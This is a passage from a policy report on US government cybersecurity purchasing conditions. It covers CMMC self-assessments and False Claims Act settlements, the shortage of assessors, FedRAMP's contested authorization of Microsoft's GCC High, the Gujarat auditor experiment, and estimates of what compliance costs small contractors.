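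Only 60% of survey respondents had a current score on file, so at least 36% were confident about a score they had not filed or kept up to date. Contractors who called themselves "very confident" averaged 2.48 correct answers on a four-question test about the suspension, the same as those who were "somewhat confident". Many contractors may honestly believe that they comply.

### Settlements for false scores

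The False Claims Act lets the government recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. Some settlements under the act give the clearest comparisons between the score a contractor declared and its actual score.

| Contractor | Settlement | Declared score | Later finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOGZONE, 2026 | $507,144 | 110 | −170, according to DIBCAC |
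| MORSECORP, 2025 | $4.6 million | 104 | −142, according to a consultant the company had hired |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation, 2025 | $875,000 | 98 | The government alleged that the score described a "fictitious" computing environment |

LOGZONE, an Alabama company with two Navy contracts, had claimed a perfect score, but its actual score was −170. It had lost 280 of the 313 points at stake, so it must have failed at least 76 of the 110 requirements. A mistake about one or two technical details cannot explain a gap that large. MORSECORP learned its real score in July 2022 but did not correct the official record until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

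These cases show how far a declared score can be from the truth, but not how often scores are that inaccurate, because prosecutors have reason to pursue the worst examples. Settlements also usually resolve allegations without a trial.

How well the law deters contractors depends on how likely they are to be caught. The Pentagon expected nearly 80,000 contractors to need an outside certificate under CMMC. If prosecutors caught 100 of them a year, far more than the handful of settlements suggests, each would face a one-in-800 chance of detection that year. The hypothetical machine shop described earlier, with $1 million in yearly sales, would save $70,000 a year by not complying, so the penalty would have to exceed $56 million to make compliance cheaper.

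Contractors may still overestimate the danger. In the Kiteworks survey, 84% were concerned about the False Claims Act. According to Kiteworks, the LOGZONE case began with a routine government audit rather than a whistleblower, so a contractor can face a case even if no employee reports it.

### What certification changed before the suspension

About 2,000 contractors obtained Level 2 certificates from outside assessors between early 2025 and August 2026, according to The Cyber AB's *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026). The Cyber AB, the nonprofit that accredits those assessors, was urging the Pentagon to keep them. The certified firms were about 2.5% of the contractors expected to need a certificate. Most of them acted before the general deadline, so they were probably better prepared than the rest.

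In the CyberSheath survey, nearly all the contractors that had undergone an outside assessment had paid a service provider or adviser to help them prepare, but only 63% said they passed on the first attempt. If their answers are accurate, assessors found disqualifying gaps at more than a third of these firms, which had presumably thought they were ready. The pass rate among all contractors would probably have been lower, because a firm that knew it was unprepared could put off its assessment.

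To learn whether certified contractors changed anything, researchers would need to compare each firm's inspected scores from before and after it prepared for certification. The Pentagon has some relevant records. Henderson and Spence's 2022 presentation compared the average of companies' first reported scores with the average of their updated scores, but a company can also raise its score by correcting a paperwork mistake, without changing its practices.

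The Cyber AB's experience suggests that preparing for an inspection produces both better security and more paperwork. It had to meet the same standard and pass a DIBCAC inspection, so it hired an outside security provider and set up a separate Microsoft environment for CUI. It said two-factor login, tighter access rules, log monitoring and prompt repairs reduced risk the most. But it also wrote documents in the wording it expected assessors to want, and ran some exercises only to satisfy them.

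It admitted that its earlier self-assessments had lacked rigor. Technical staff who report a gap to their managers may appear to be reporting their own poor work. An outside assessor does not have that problem, but it has a different conflict of interest if the contractor pays it.

### Whether there were enough assessors

GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (March 2026) warned that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. In December 2025 the program had 92 authorized assessment organizations and 633 certified assessors. Another 28 organizations were waiting to join, and half of those had already passed their own DIBCAC inspection.

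If 80,000 contractors each needed a certificate every three years, assessors would have to complete about 26,700 assessments a year, or 290 for each of the 92 organizations. The number of assessors may be the tighter limit, because the rules require at least three on every assessment. The table shows how the workload changes with The Cyber AB's August 2026 figures, and with its proposal to allow teams of two.

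| Assessors available | Organizations | Yearly assessments per organization | Yearly assessments per team | Working days per assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 633, in teams of three | 92 | 290 | 126 | 2 |
| 1,100, in teams of three | 110 | 242 | 73 | 3.4 |
| 1,100, in teams of two | 110 | 242 | 48 | 5.2 |

This assumes every assessor is busy on all 250 working days of the year. A team must judge 320 points in each assessment, so finishing one every two days would leave little time to examine a complicated network. The actual pace was far slower. The 2,000 certificates average roughly a dozen a year per organization, though demand was also low because most contractors did not yet need one.

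Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, reported experts' view that the program needed thousands of outside assessors instead of about 100. Adding more takes time, partly because each must pass a government background check, which The Cyber AB said takes several months. DCMA, the Pentagon agency that runs DIBCAC, also says only DIBCAC may inspect new assessment organizations.

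The shortage looks less severe over a longer period. The Pentagon planned to phase the requirement in by late 2028, and the number of certified assessors grew by nearly 60 a month between December 2025 and August 2026. At that rate, there would be about 2,700 by the end of 2028. Each team of three would then need to complete about 29 assessments a year, or one every eight or nine working days. This supports The Cyber AB's claim that capacity would have caught up by then, but only if people kept training for the work. They have less reason to train while the Pentagon does not require the certificates.

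Pentagon officials told GAO that they could handle shortages by waiving the assessment requirement. GAO replied that frequent waivers could defeat the program's purpose of verifying compliance. The Pentagon's guidance also ruled out waivers for work that only contractors with security clearances may do, so their subcontractors would still have needed certificates even if the queue was long. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to document such risks and plan for them.

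### Whether to bring back outside checks

The Cyber AB argues that the Pentagon can learn whether contractors comply only by asking them, inspecting them itself or using outside assessors. It says that asking has failed and that the government could not build a large enough inspection force. *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026) also opposes loosening the standard. Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, helped create CMMC, so she has a stake in its reputation.

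The audits are strong evidence that self-assessment misses serious problems. There is less evidence that outside certification keeps contractors secure for the three years a certificate lasts. A contractor could pass and stop reading its logs a month later. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wants a program that relies less on checks at a single moment, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

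The Cyber AB concedes part of this criticism. A certified contractor that significantly changes its network must pay for another full assessment, which gives it a reason to postpone security improvements. The Cyber AB proposes letting assessors check only what has changed and reducing the burden on contractors that continuously monitor their systems.

Critics also object to the cost and rigidity of the requirements. SC Media reported that the Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses to its review of the program, and that over half supported the suspension. The responses are not a representative sample, because those who felt most burdened had the most reason to respond. *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) describes a higher-education technology association's request for more flexible requirements and better access to Pentagon experts. More flexibility could help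 a university protect an unusual research network, but it would also make compliance harder to judge.

In October the Pentagon's reform task force outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). For now, the Pentagon relies on self-assessment and selected government inspections. It could learn much more from those inspections by choosing some contractors at random. A random sample of 300 would let it estimate, to within about six percentage points, the share of contractors that had overstated their scores. But with 80,000 contractors, each would have less than a 0.4% chance of being inspected, so the inspections would measure false declarations much better than they would deter them.

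## Case reports and a field experiment: paper compliance and paid assessors

Third-party assessments can also miss serious problems. Outsiders rarely see how reviewers decide to approve a supplier, so most of what we know about these failures comes from investigations of individual cases.

### GCC High: approval without the evidence

GCC High is a version of Microsoft's office software, including email and the Teams messaging service, for sensitive government data. The Justice Department approved it in early 2020, after an assessor hired by Microsoft examined it. FedRAMP received the package that April for a final check, which took almost five years. ProPublica reconstructed the dispute in 2026 from internal memos, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

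FedRAMP requires providers to encrypt data as it travels between servers. Its reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing the path data takes through each service and where the service encrypts and decrypts it. Microsoft said this was too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with email alone. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper that described its encryption strategy but not where on the path it encrypted data. The reviewers then supplied a template, but the diagrams Microsoft returned still lacked the detail they wanted. Former reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely provided that detail.

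Microsoft says it gave FedRAMP "comprehensive documentation" and fixed problems where possible. John Bergin, its main contact with the government, said the diagrams were always missing something because FedRAMP had no standard for them. But two people who had helped build cloud services for federal customers said Microsoft's own engineers had struggled to map its products, which rest partly on decades-old code. If so, the missing diagrams were more than a paperwork problem, because a company that cannot trace its data cannot be sure it encrypts the data everywhere.

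FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023, after 480 hours and 18 technical sessions, and told Microsoft it would have to start again. Microsoft objected, and the Justice Department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, supported Microsoft at a meeting that December. In 2024 a new FedRAMP director restarted the review with a new team, which got through only two of the many services, email and Teams. The team found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them, and reported a "lack of confidence" in assessing the system's overall security. FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024, with conditions for continued oversight and a cover report that warned agencies of unknown risks.

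The team's summary says the reason was that refusing would have affected the agencies that already used the service. FedRAMP let agencies deploy it during the review, and the Marketplace listed it as "in process", which helped Microsoft advertise it. Other agencies adopted it, and so did defense contractors such as Boeing.

Early sales weakened the condition in two ways. Microsoft, like other providers that could sell without authorization, had less to gain from getting it. Each new customer also made refusal more expensive for the government. If moving to another service costs each agency $20 million, refusing approval costs the government $20 million when one agency uses the service and $200 million when ten do, even if the service is no safer than before. A supplier that expects this has a reason to sell to agencies before answering questions about its service.

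The Justice Department had a stake in the outcome too, because it had vouched for GCC High and could not easily stop using it. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025. The company told ProPublica that the hiring had "absolutely no connection" to the decisions about GCC High, and that Rogers stood by the department's evaluation.

The General Services Administration did not answer ProPublica's questions about GCC High, but said FedRAMP's role is only to make sure agencies have enough information to judge the risk. GCC High doesn't clearly meet even that standard, since the reviewers wrote that the gaps impaired agencies' ability to make informed decisions. Microsoft says it never received these findings and that it has met the conditions of its authorization.

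According to the reviewers, Microsoft did not document its encryption as required, but they never established whether it also broke the requirement to encrypt. The case differs from ordinary paper compliance because even the documents were incomplete.

### The engineers in China

Microsoft also used engineers based in China to maintain government cloud systems, including GCC High. The Justice Department required that only US citizens help operate or maintain its systems, unless it granted a waiver. The Pentagon barred foreigners from accessing its most sensitive data.

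Microsoft acknowledges that the written security plan it gave the Justice Department did not mention foreign engineers, but says it told department officials about them before 2020. A department employee told ProPublica that officials learned about the engineers from its 2025 reporting. Microsoft described the engineers' work as "tightly monitored" and has since stopped using China-based engineers on government systems.

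The Justice Department's condition was clear, so Microsoft appears to have broken it unless the department had granted a waiver. The Pentagon's rule concerned access to data, which leaves more room for argument about what the engineers could see. The Pentagon opened an investigation. The case also shows a weakness in reviews that start from the supplier's own description of its system. An assessor can test each statement in a security plan but may not ask about something the plan leaves out.

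### The 2023 intrusion: a gap in the requirements

When someone logs in to an online email service, the service issues a token that keeps them logged in. The service signs each token with a secret key, so anyone who steals the key can forge tokens. In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

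These figures come from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a panel of officials and private experts that examined major cyber incidents for the government, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. But it was still replacing such keys by hand, and it stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no alarm for keys that were too old. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a software flaw let it open business and government accounts as well. When the board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

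According to ProPublica, the hackers had entered GCC, the cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud, which FedRAMP had authorized. But the board found that the government did not consistently require sound key management or token issuance. A provider could therefore meet the government's requirements while still using a seven-year-old key.

Other cloud companies had better protection, though no buyer had required it. The board found that controls already in place at other providers could have blocked or detected the 2023 intrusion. Google rebuilt its login system after hackers attacked it in 2009. It automated the replacement of keys where it could and began recording the tokens it issued so that it could recognize forgeries. The attack seems to have changed Google's practice more than any purchasing condition did.

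The government had also left a useful safeguard optional, a log of access to mailboxes. The State Department discovered the intrusion because it had paid for a premium license that included this log, which agencies with cheaper licenses did not have. The board recommended that FedRAMP require providers to give customers such logs at no extra cost, and that FedRAMP periodically re-examine old authorizations and hold special reviews in especially serious situations. The board also suggested contract terms requiring providers to report suspected attacks by foreign states.

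The intrusion briefly made FedRAMP tougher. A White House official asked FedRAMP's interim director for a briefing, and the director came away believing the White House would support a firm line with Microsoft. Within months, the director ended the GCC High review. A year later, pressure from existing customers outweighed this firmer stance.

### A criminal case over false statements

The clearest allegation of deception is against a former manager at Accenture, a large technology contractor. The U.S. Department of Justice announced her indictment in *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025). Prosecutors allege that in 2020 and 2021 she claimed a cloud platform met FedRAMP's High requirements, despite repeated warnings that it lacked access controls, logging and monitoring. According to the law firm WSGR, six agencies used the platform or planned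 to, under contracts worth about $250 million.

The indictment also alleges that the manager hid deficiencies from the third-party assessors and told colleagues to conceal the true state of the system during tests and demonstrations. If the allegations are true, the supplier met the condition only on paper. The manager has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge Accenture, which says it reported the matter to the government itself.

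Foley's *DOJ Charges Former Executive in Criminal Case Alleging Cybersecurity Compliance Fraud* treats the case as a step beyond the civil suits the government has usually brought over cybersecurity claims, such as those against defense contractors for false self-assessments. Criminal charges change the incentives for employees, because a company can treat a settlement as a cost of business, but an individual convicted of the most serious charge here faces up to 20 years in prison.

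### Why a paid assessor might be lenient

Companies seeking FedRAMP authorization hire their own assessors. An assessor known for being strict may lose clients to a more lenient competitor, but an assessor that passes a bad system risks losing its accreditation.

Suppose an assessor expects to make $250,000 in profit from a client over the next few years, and would lose the client if it wrote an unfavorable report. If FedRAMP caught it hiding problems, it would lose its whole business, which is worth $5 million. Honesty is then more profitable only if the chance of being caught is above 5%. A bigger client raises that threshold, so the conflict of interest is worst for the suppliers that the most agencies depend on.

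GCC High offers some evidence of this conflict. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that two assessors Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, privately admitted in 2020 that they could hardly get the information they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such concerns confidentially if they were unwilling to put them in official reports. This private channel brought problems to light, but assessors would not have needed it if they had been free to raise those problems openly.

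Kratos "absolutely refutes" the suggestion that it would approve a product it could not fully examine. It says Microsoft supplied all the required diagrams, and it does not regard its talks with FedRAMP as a back channel. Coalfire declined to respond. FedRAMP thought Kratos should push Microsoft harder, and it put Kratos on a corrective plan that could have ended in the loss of Kratos's accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the plan but gave some of its assessors more training.

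The General Services Administration denies that the payment system creates an inherent conflict for professional auditors who meet their ethical and contractual duties. Bergin argued that FedRAMP should accept the assessors' findings because it approves the assessors. That would be reasonable if approval ensured independence. An experiment in India tested whether accredited auditors report honestly when the firms they audit pay them.

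### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The rules already contained safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

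Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile mill. Some auditors were probably inventing at least part of their data.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants over two years. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to the new system and left the rest under the old one, so the two groups should otherwise have been alike.

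The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

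Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system. The table compares the auditors' readings with the re-checks across all pollutants.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap between them | 29 points | 5 points |

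The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Compliance in the auditors' reports fell by 18 points, although the re-checks suggested that actual compliance had, if anything, risen. A government that improves its checks on suppliers should therefore expect reported compliance to drop at first.

Under the old system, 73% of auditors' readings for airborne particles fell just below the legal limit. In the re-checks, only 19% fell in the same range, and 59% were over the limit. The auditors had apparently chosen numbers that would pass without attracting attention, rather than reporting real readings from plants that had cleaned up just enough to pass.

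Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from changed incentives and not simply from better auditors. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay itself mattered, but the researchers had not randomized its timing.

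### Whether the factories became cleaner

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between plants) lower under the new system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was not statistically significant. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, though the researchers had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

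The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants, many of which still stayed above the legal limit. The researchers link this to the regulator saving its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, so a count of passes and failures would have missed most of the benefit.

Honest reports changed the plants' behavior because the regulator was willing to act on them. In the year before the study, it had cited about a quarter of the plants for violations and cut off water or power to about a tenth. By contrast, FedRAMP's reviewers reported serious doubts about GCC High, but the government had become too dependent on the service to refuse it. A better assessor might have raised these doubts sooner, although that would have helped only if FedRAMP had acted before other agencies signed up.

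The results may not carry over fully to cybersecurity. A second team can measure the same chimney with the same instrument, whereas two competent assessors may disagree about whether a company reviews its logs adequately. American assessors may also be more honest than auditors in a market where the usual fee did not cover the work. But they still have an incentive to be lenient, and judgments that are hard to verify give them more room to act on it.

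Random assignment also would not stop a supplier from staging demonstrations for an honest assessor, as prosecutors allege happened in the Accenture case. Factories in Gujarat knew when auditors were coming and could have run their pollution controls only for that day. The unannounced re-checks addressed that problem, and a security program could do the same by testing a live system without warning.

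The main obstacle would be FedRAMP's capacity. If each of the 557 services in its Marketplace had one assessment a year, re-checking 20% would mean about 110 extra visits. ProPublica reported that FedRAMP had roughly two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, so it would probably have to pay outside experts, as the researchers in Gujarat did. To reduce the work, each re-check could cover a few important safeguards instead of the whole system.

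### Gaps that remain under full compliance

Honest assessors can verify only what a standard requires. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) looked for security problems that would remain even if an organization followed a standard perfectly. They found 148 in a line-by-line reading of three American standards, which cover federal tax information, card payments and the electric grid. They then asked four experts to check 49 of these problems, giving priority to the most serious.

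| Standard | Problems found | Checked by experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax information | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Card payments | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electric grid | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

"Confirmed" means an expert had seen the problem, or its consequences, in a real organization. The expert on the grid standard, who had helped write it, confirmed only one problem but thought most of the others could occur somewhere.

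Some of the problems were simple omissions. The tax standard did not require technicians to check a backup before restoring it after an attack, so they could reinstall a system the attacker had already infected. The grid standard let companies delete security logs after 90 days, although skilled intruders can stay hidden for years. In 2023, Microsoft could not trace the theft of its key because it lacked the necessary logs.

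Other requirements could make security worse. The tax standard required users to change their passwords regularly, which encourages people to write them down. The payment standard required extra checks of companies that used automated monitoring for unauthorized wireless devices, so a company could avoid the checks by not using such monitoring. The grid regulator fined companies even for violations they had reported themselves, which gave them a reason not to look closely for violations.

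All four experts had seen auditors use these standards as checklists, though the standards were not necessarily meant to work that way. One card payment assessor said that companies often put off repairs and then assigned one or two people to them full time for 30 to 40 days before an inspection. The retailer Target passed its card payment audit in September 2013 and had a large data breach that November.

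Stevens and colleagues did not examine FedRAMP's requirements or NIST SP 800-171, so their counts do not apply to cloud providers or defense contractors. They also assumed that an organization would do only what the standard required, but many do more. New York City's cyber agency, where two of the experts worked, had closed several of the gaps with its own measures. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) is a follow-up study of organizations that add their own safeguards because they believe the official ones fall short. A gap in a standard therefore shows what a supplier could omit and still comply, but not what most suppliers do.

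Correcting a standard can be slow. The researchers contacted the Internal Revenue Service nine times over three months and received only automated replies. The council behind the payment standard was more responsive and changed one section before the next edition came out.

### How often these failures happen

A single case, the 2024 approval of Microsoft's GCC High, is enough to show that FedRAMP can authorize a service its own reviewers do not trust. Case reports also record what officials knew and why they acted, which a count of authorizations does not. Without the internal summary, outsiders could have taken the approval as a sign that Microsoft had finally answered the reviewers' questions.

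But investigators choose cases because something went wrong. ProPublica had little reason to spend months on an uneventful approval, and the government asked the board to review the email service because it had been hacked. ProPublica reports that FedRAMP had earlier authorized many packages with missing details, so GCC High was probably not the only weak one. However, it gives no figure, and a missing detail may be trivial.

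The researchers in Gujarat could estimate how common false reports were because they re-checked many plants, including ones nobody suspected. FedRAMP could do the same with its existing files. If independent experts re-examined 50 randomly chosen authorized services and found adequate evidence for every one, the government could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of all authorizations lacked such evidence.

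## Cost estimates: what compliance costs and who pays

Estimates of what a purchasing condition costs often mix up three things: the security or environmental work itself, the preparation of evidence, and the assessment. If a machine shop must introduce two-factor login, for example, the work is buying the login tool and keeping it running. Preparing evidence means writing a login policy and collecting records that show the tool is on. The assessment is a visit from somebody who tests the tool. Only the work protects files directly, and it can cost far more than the other two.

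### The Pentagon's $102,000

In its main CMMC rule, the Department of Defense (2024) estimated that a small firm would spend $101,752 to get a Level 2 certificate from an outside assessor.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Planning and gathering evidence | $20,699 |
| The firm's own staff and consultants during the assessment | $45,509 |
| The assessor's fee | $31,234 |
| Reporting the results and affirming compliance | $4,310 |
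| Security work | $0 |

The assessor therefore receives less than a third of the money. The largest expense is about $45,800 for an outside IT company, which the Pentagon expects a small firm to hire for 176 hours of work on the assessment at $260 an hour. A company director would spend another 126 hours. Two further annual affirmations bring the total to $104,670 over the three years a certificate lasts. A Level 2 self-assessment would cost $37,196 over the same period, so outside checking adds about $67,000.

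The Pentagon calculated the assessor's fee rather than using a market price. It assumed a team of three would work 120 hours in total, or a full week each. The shortage of assessors would probably have pushed fees up if outside certification had gone ahead. The Pentagon also assumed that every firm would pass on the first attempt, although many of the assessed contractors in CyberSheath's survey did not.

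The Pentagon estimates that certification would cost a larger company $117,768 over three years, only about $13,000 more than a small one, according to Graham's *The real reason CMMC costs are shocking companies*. Graham, who works for Redspin, a company in the CMMC business, argues that the real gap is much wider because large networks are harder to assess. Even so, small firms would spend a far larger share of their revenue. By the Pentagon's figures, certification would take 1.7% of the yearly revenue of a firm with $2 million in sales, but 0.02% for a firm with $200 million.

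Handling a smaller amount of sensitive information does not reduce the cost much. One company told the Department of Defense that it had received 30 controlled documents in three years, on ten computers. At $101,752, an assessment would cost it about $3,400 per document. The department replied that protecting one document takes the same safeguards as protecting many.

A firm can save money by keeping CUI in an enclave, a small separate part of its network, so the assessor has less to examine. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy asked for guidance on how to build one, but the Pentagon refused to give specific instructions, saying that every company's network is different. Buyers can undo the saving by marking too much information as CUI, which brings more computers and employees into the assessment. Contractors have complained to the Pentagon about inconsistent marking,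 according to SC Media.

### Why the security work counts as zero

The Pentagon left the security work out of its CMMC cost estimate because contractors that handle CUI have had to do that work since the end of 2017. On this view, a contractor that now has to buy encryption software should have bought it years ago, so the expense is not a cost of CMMC.

Companies objected that this ignores firms that have never sold to the Pentagon and so never had to meet the earlier requirement. The Department of Defense answered that the cost is not attributable to CMMC "even for new or aspiring defense contractors". Excluding the cost is a reasonable way to measure what CMMC adds to the existing rules, but a poor guide to whether a firm will bid, because the firm must pay for the encryption whichever rule requires it.

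The Pentagon does include the cost of security work in its estimates when the requirements are new. For Level 3, which adds 24 requirements, it estimated that a small firm would spend $2.7 million at the start and $490,000 a year afterwards. These requirements are meant to stop sophisticated attackers, so their cost is a poor guide to that of the 110 basic ones. The Level 3 assessment itself would cost far less than the work it checks, about $9,000 by the Pentagon's estimate, partly because government assessors do it for free.

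The later contract rule, the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025), counts only the cost of uploading self-assessments and affirming compliance. It leaves the technical costs to the 2024 rule, which in turn refers questions about security work to a rule from 2016.

### The Small Business Administration's $594,000

The much higher figure in the political debate comes from the Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency that supports small firms. When the Pentagon suspended outside certification in July 2026, the SBA (2026) welcomed the decision and estimated that total compliance costs could reach about $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that may assess itself.

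CSIS presents the $594,000 as a total that includes security work, such as dividing up a network, buying login tools or building a separate environment for CUI. It also lists recurring costs, including software licenses, monitoring, training and security staff. If the SBA's total includes the Pentagon's $102,000, about $492,000 is left for everything else.

The SBA's figure is less reliable than the Pentagon's. It comes from a news release that gives no breakdown, method or time period, and the release's phrase "can reach" describes an expensive case, not a typical one. The SBA's Office of Advocacy had warned of high costs in its comments on the proposed rule, but the comments that the Pentagon published contain no dollar estimate. Still, a total in the hundreds of thousands of dollars is plausible for a firm that starts with almost none of the safeguards.

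The SBA's two figures also suggest that the suspension saves firms less than the headline number implies. They differ by about $205,000, so roughly two-thirds of the cost remains under self-assessment. That gap is about three times the $67,000 difference in the Pentagon's estimates, and the release does not explain why. The gap may be larger because firms that need an outside assessment have more to protect.

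### FedRAMP: from $12,000 to $3.7 million

No comparable cost figures exist for FedRAMP. GAO asked six agencies and 13 cloud providers what they had spent on authorizations from 2020 to 2022. Agencies' estimates for sponsoring a service ranged from about $12,000 to $706,000. Eight of the providers gave estimates, which ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and totaled $12.4 million, an average of about $1.6 million.

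Much of this variation comes from what each organization counted. Four of the eight left out their own labor and contractors, and only three included infrastructure work. One provider reported $367,000, which covered only its assessor, while a small business reported $3 million, which included staff, contractors, the assessor and changes to its infrastructure. The small business may not have found authorization any harder than the other provider did.

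The agencies' estimates were no more consistent. The Department of Veterans Affairs estimated about $380,000 for each of the 27 services it sponsored, while the SBA estimated about $18,000 for each of its two. Both multiplied average hours by a labor rate. The Treasury instead used project budgets and included the cost of authorizing its own systems that ran on the cloud service. Homeland Security also included the cost of yearly assessments after approval. The Department of Labor did not track its costs at all.

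GAO blamed the White House budget office, which had asked agencies for their total spending on cloud security but had not told them to record the cost of each authorization. The government therefore cannot tell whether its reforms make authorization cheaper. The missing data also makes planning harder. According to MeriTalk, GAO's David Hinchman said in 2024 that an agency without an estimate to show its chief financial officer faces a "huge" obstacle to getting a cloud service funded.

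Another problem with the old route is that the sponsor pays for a review that other agencies can reuse, which gives every agency a reason to wait for another to go first. If five agencies, about the average for each service in April 2023, had shared Veterans Affairs' $380,000 equally, each would have paid $76,000. Four providers told GAO that they struggled to find a sponsor, and some agencies wanted to use a service but not to pay for sponsoring it.

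FedRAMP 20x should cost less for a provider that can offer agencies its ordinary commercial product, although the provider may have to pay to build automated checks. GAO's figures all predate 20x, so they don't measure how much a provider saves.

### Green purchasing

LEED certification also involves separate costs for paperwork and for the building improvements themselves. Simcoe and Toffel put the extra design and documentation for a typical project at roughly $30,000, which does not include better windows or a more efficient boiler. Like the cost of a CMMC assessment, this expense is hardest on small projects. It equals 3% of the cost of a $1 million building but only 0.1% of the cost of a $30 million one.

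Unlike most defense suppliers, a building developer can often recover the money from private customers. LEED buildings command 3 to 5% higher rents, so an owner who collects $200,000 a year would gain $6,000 to $10,000 a year and recover the $30,000 in three to five years, if the building needed no other changes.

Green conditions can also raise the price the government pays. The natural experiments on green contracts did not compare contract prices, but the design of a condition shows how much the price could rise. If a buyer gives certified bidders a 5% discount when it ranks the bids, a certified firm can charge up to 5.3% more than its cheapest uncertified rival and still win. If that rival bids €9.8 million, the government could pay as much as €10.3 million.

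A minimum requirement puts no such ceiling on the extra price a buyer pays, because it excludes cheaper products that don't meet it. The US recycled-content program allows an exception when the recycled product is unreasonably expensive, but agencies hardly ever made exceptions for any reason. They may still have paid somewhat more on many contracts.

### Who pays under each kind of contract

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the contractor's permitted costs, usually with a fee on top. Under a fixed-price contract, the two sides agree on a price in advance, and the contractor keeps whatever it doesn't spend.

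Industry asked the Pentagon to promise that it would reimburse CMMC costs. The Pentagon declined and left its ordinary cost rules unchanged. Those rules may still let a contractor with a cost-reimbursement contract recover its spending, so CSIS goes too far in calling this "non-reimbursability". Such a contractor can charge some costs directly to the contract and spread others through overhead, the pool of shared expenses that it divides among all its work. A company that spends $300,000 on a secure network and does half its business under cost-reimbursement contracts with the Pentagon might recover $150,000 through overhead, if the government accepts the expense.

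A fixed-price contractor has to build the cost into its next bid. If every bidder faces the same cost, they can all raise their prices and the government pays. The Pentagon acknowledged that checking compliance may make its contracts more expensive. But a bidder whose rivals have already paid for their safeguards may lose the contract if it raises its price.

Suppose two machine shops compete for a three-year contract, and each would spend $900,000 a year on the work. The incumbent already has a secure network and needs only $34,000 a year for assessments, so it breaks even at $934,000 a year. The newcomer must spend $594,000 over the three years to comply, or $198,000 a year, so it breaks even at $1,098,000 a year. The incumbent can win with a bid of $1,090,000 a year and keep $156,000 of that as profit, so the newcomer's higher compliance costs can raise the price the government pays even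 when the incumbent gets the contract.

The newcomer must also pay for certification before it knows whether it will win. Bidders asked for extra time to get certified, but the Department of Defense replied that a contractor must hold the required status at the time of award. Conditional status helps only a firm that already meets most of the requirements. If the newcomer loses, it can use its certificate in other bids for three years, but in the meantime it has no contract to cover the cost.

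The Department of Defense rejected a proposal to make main contractors pay for their subcontractors' compliance. A subcontractor that sells parts at a fixed price must recover the cost of compliance through that price, even if the company it supplies has a cost-reimbursement contract.

Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon offer grants that can cover CMMC costs, according to CSIS, which also proposes ten-year federal loans. A loan would give a firm the cash to comply before its first contract, but a firm that then won nothing would still owe the money unless the government forgave the debt.

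### How much defense work a firm needs

The participation rule from the theory section gives the yearly defense sales at which a firm breaks even on compliance. If the firm keeps all its defense contracts by complying and loses them all otherwise (w = 1), those sales equal its yearly compliance cost divided by its profit margin.

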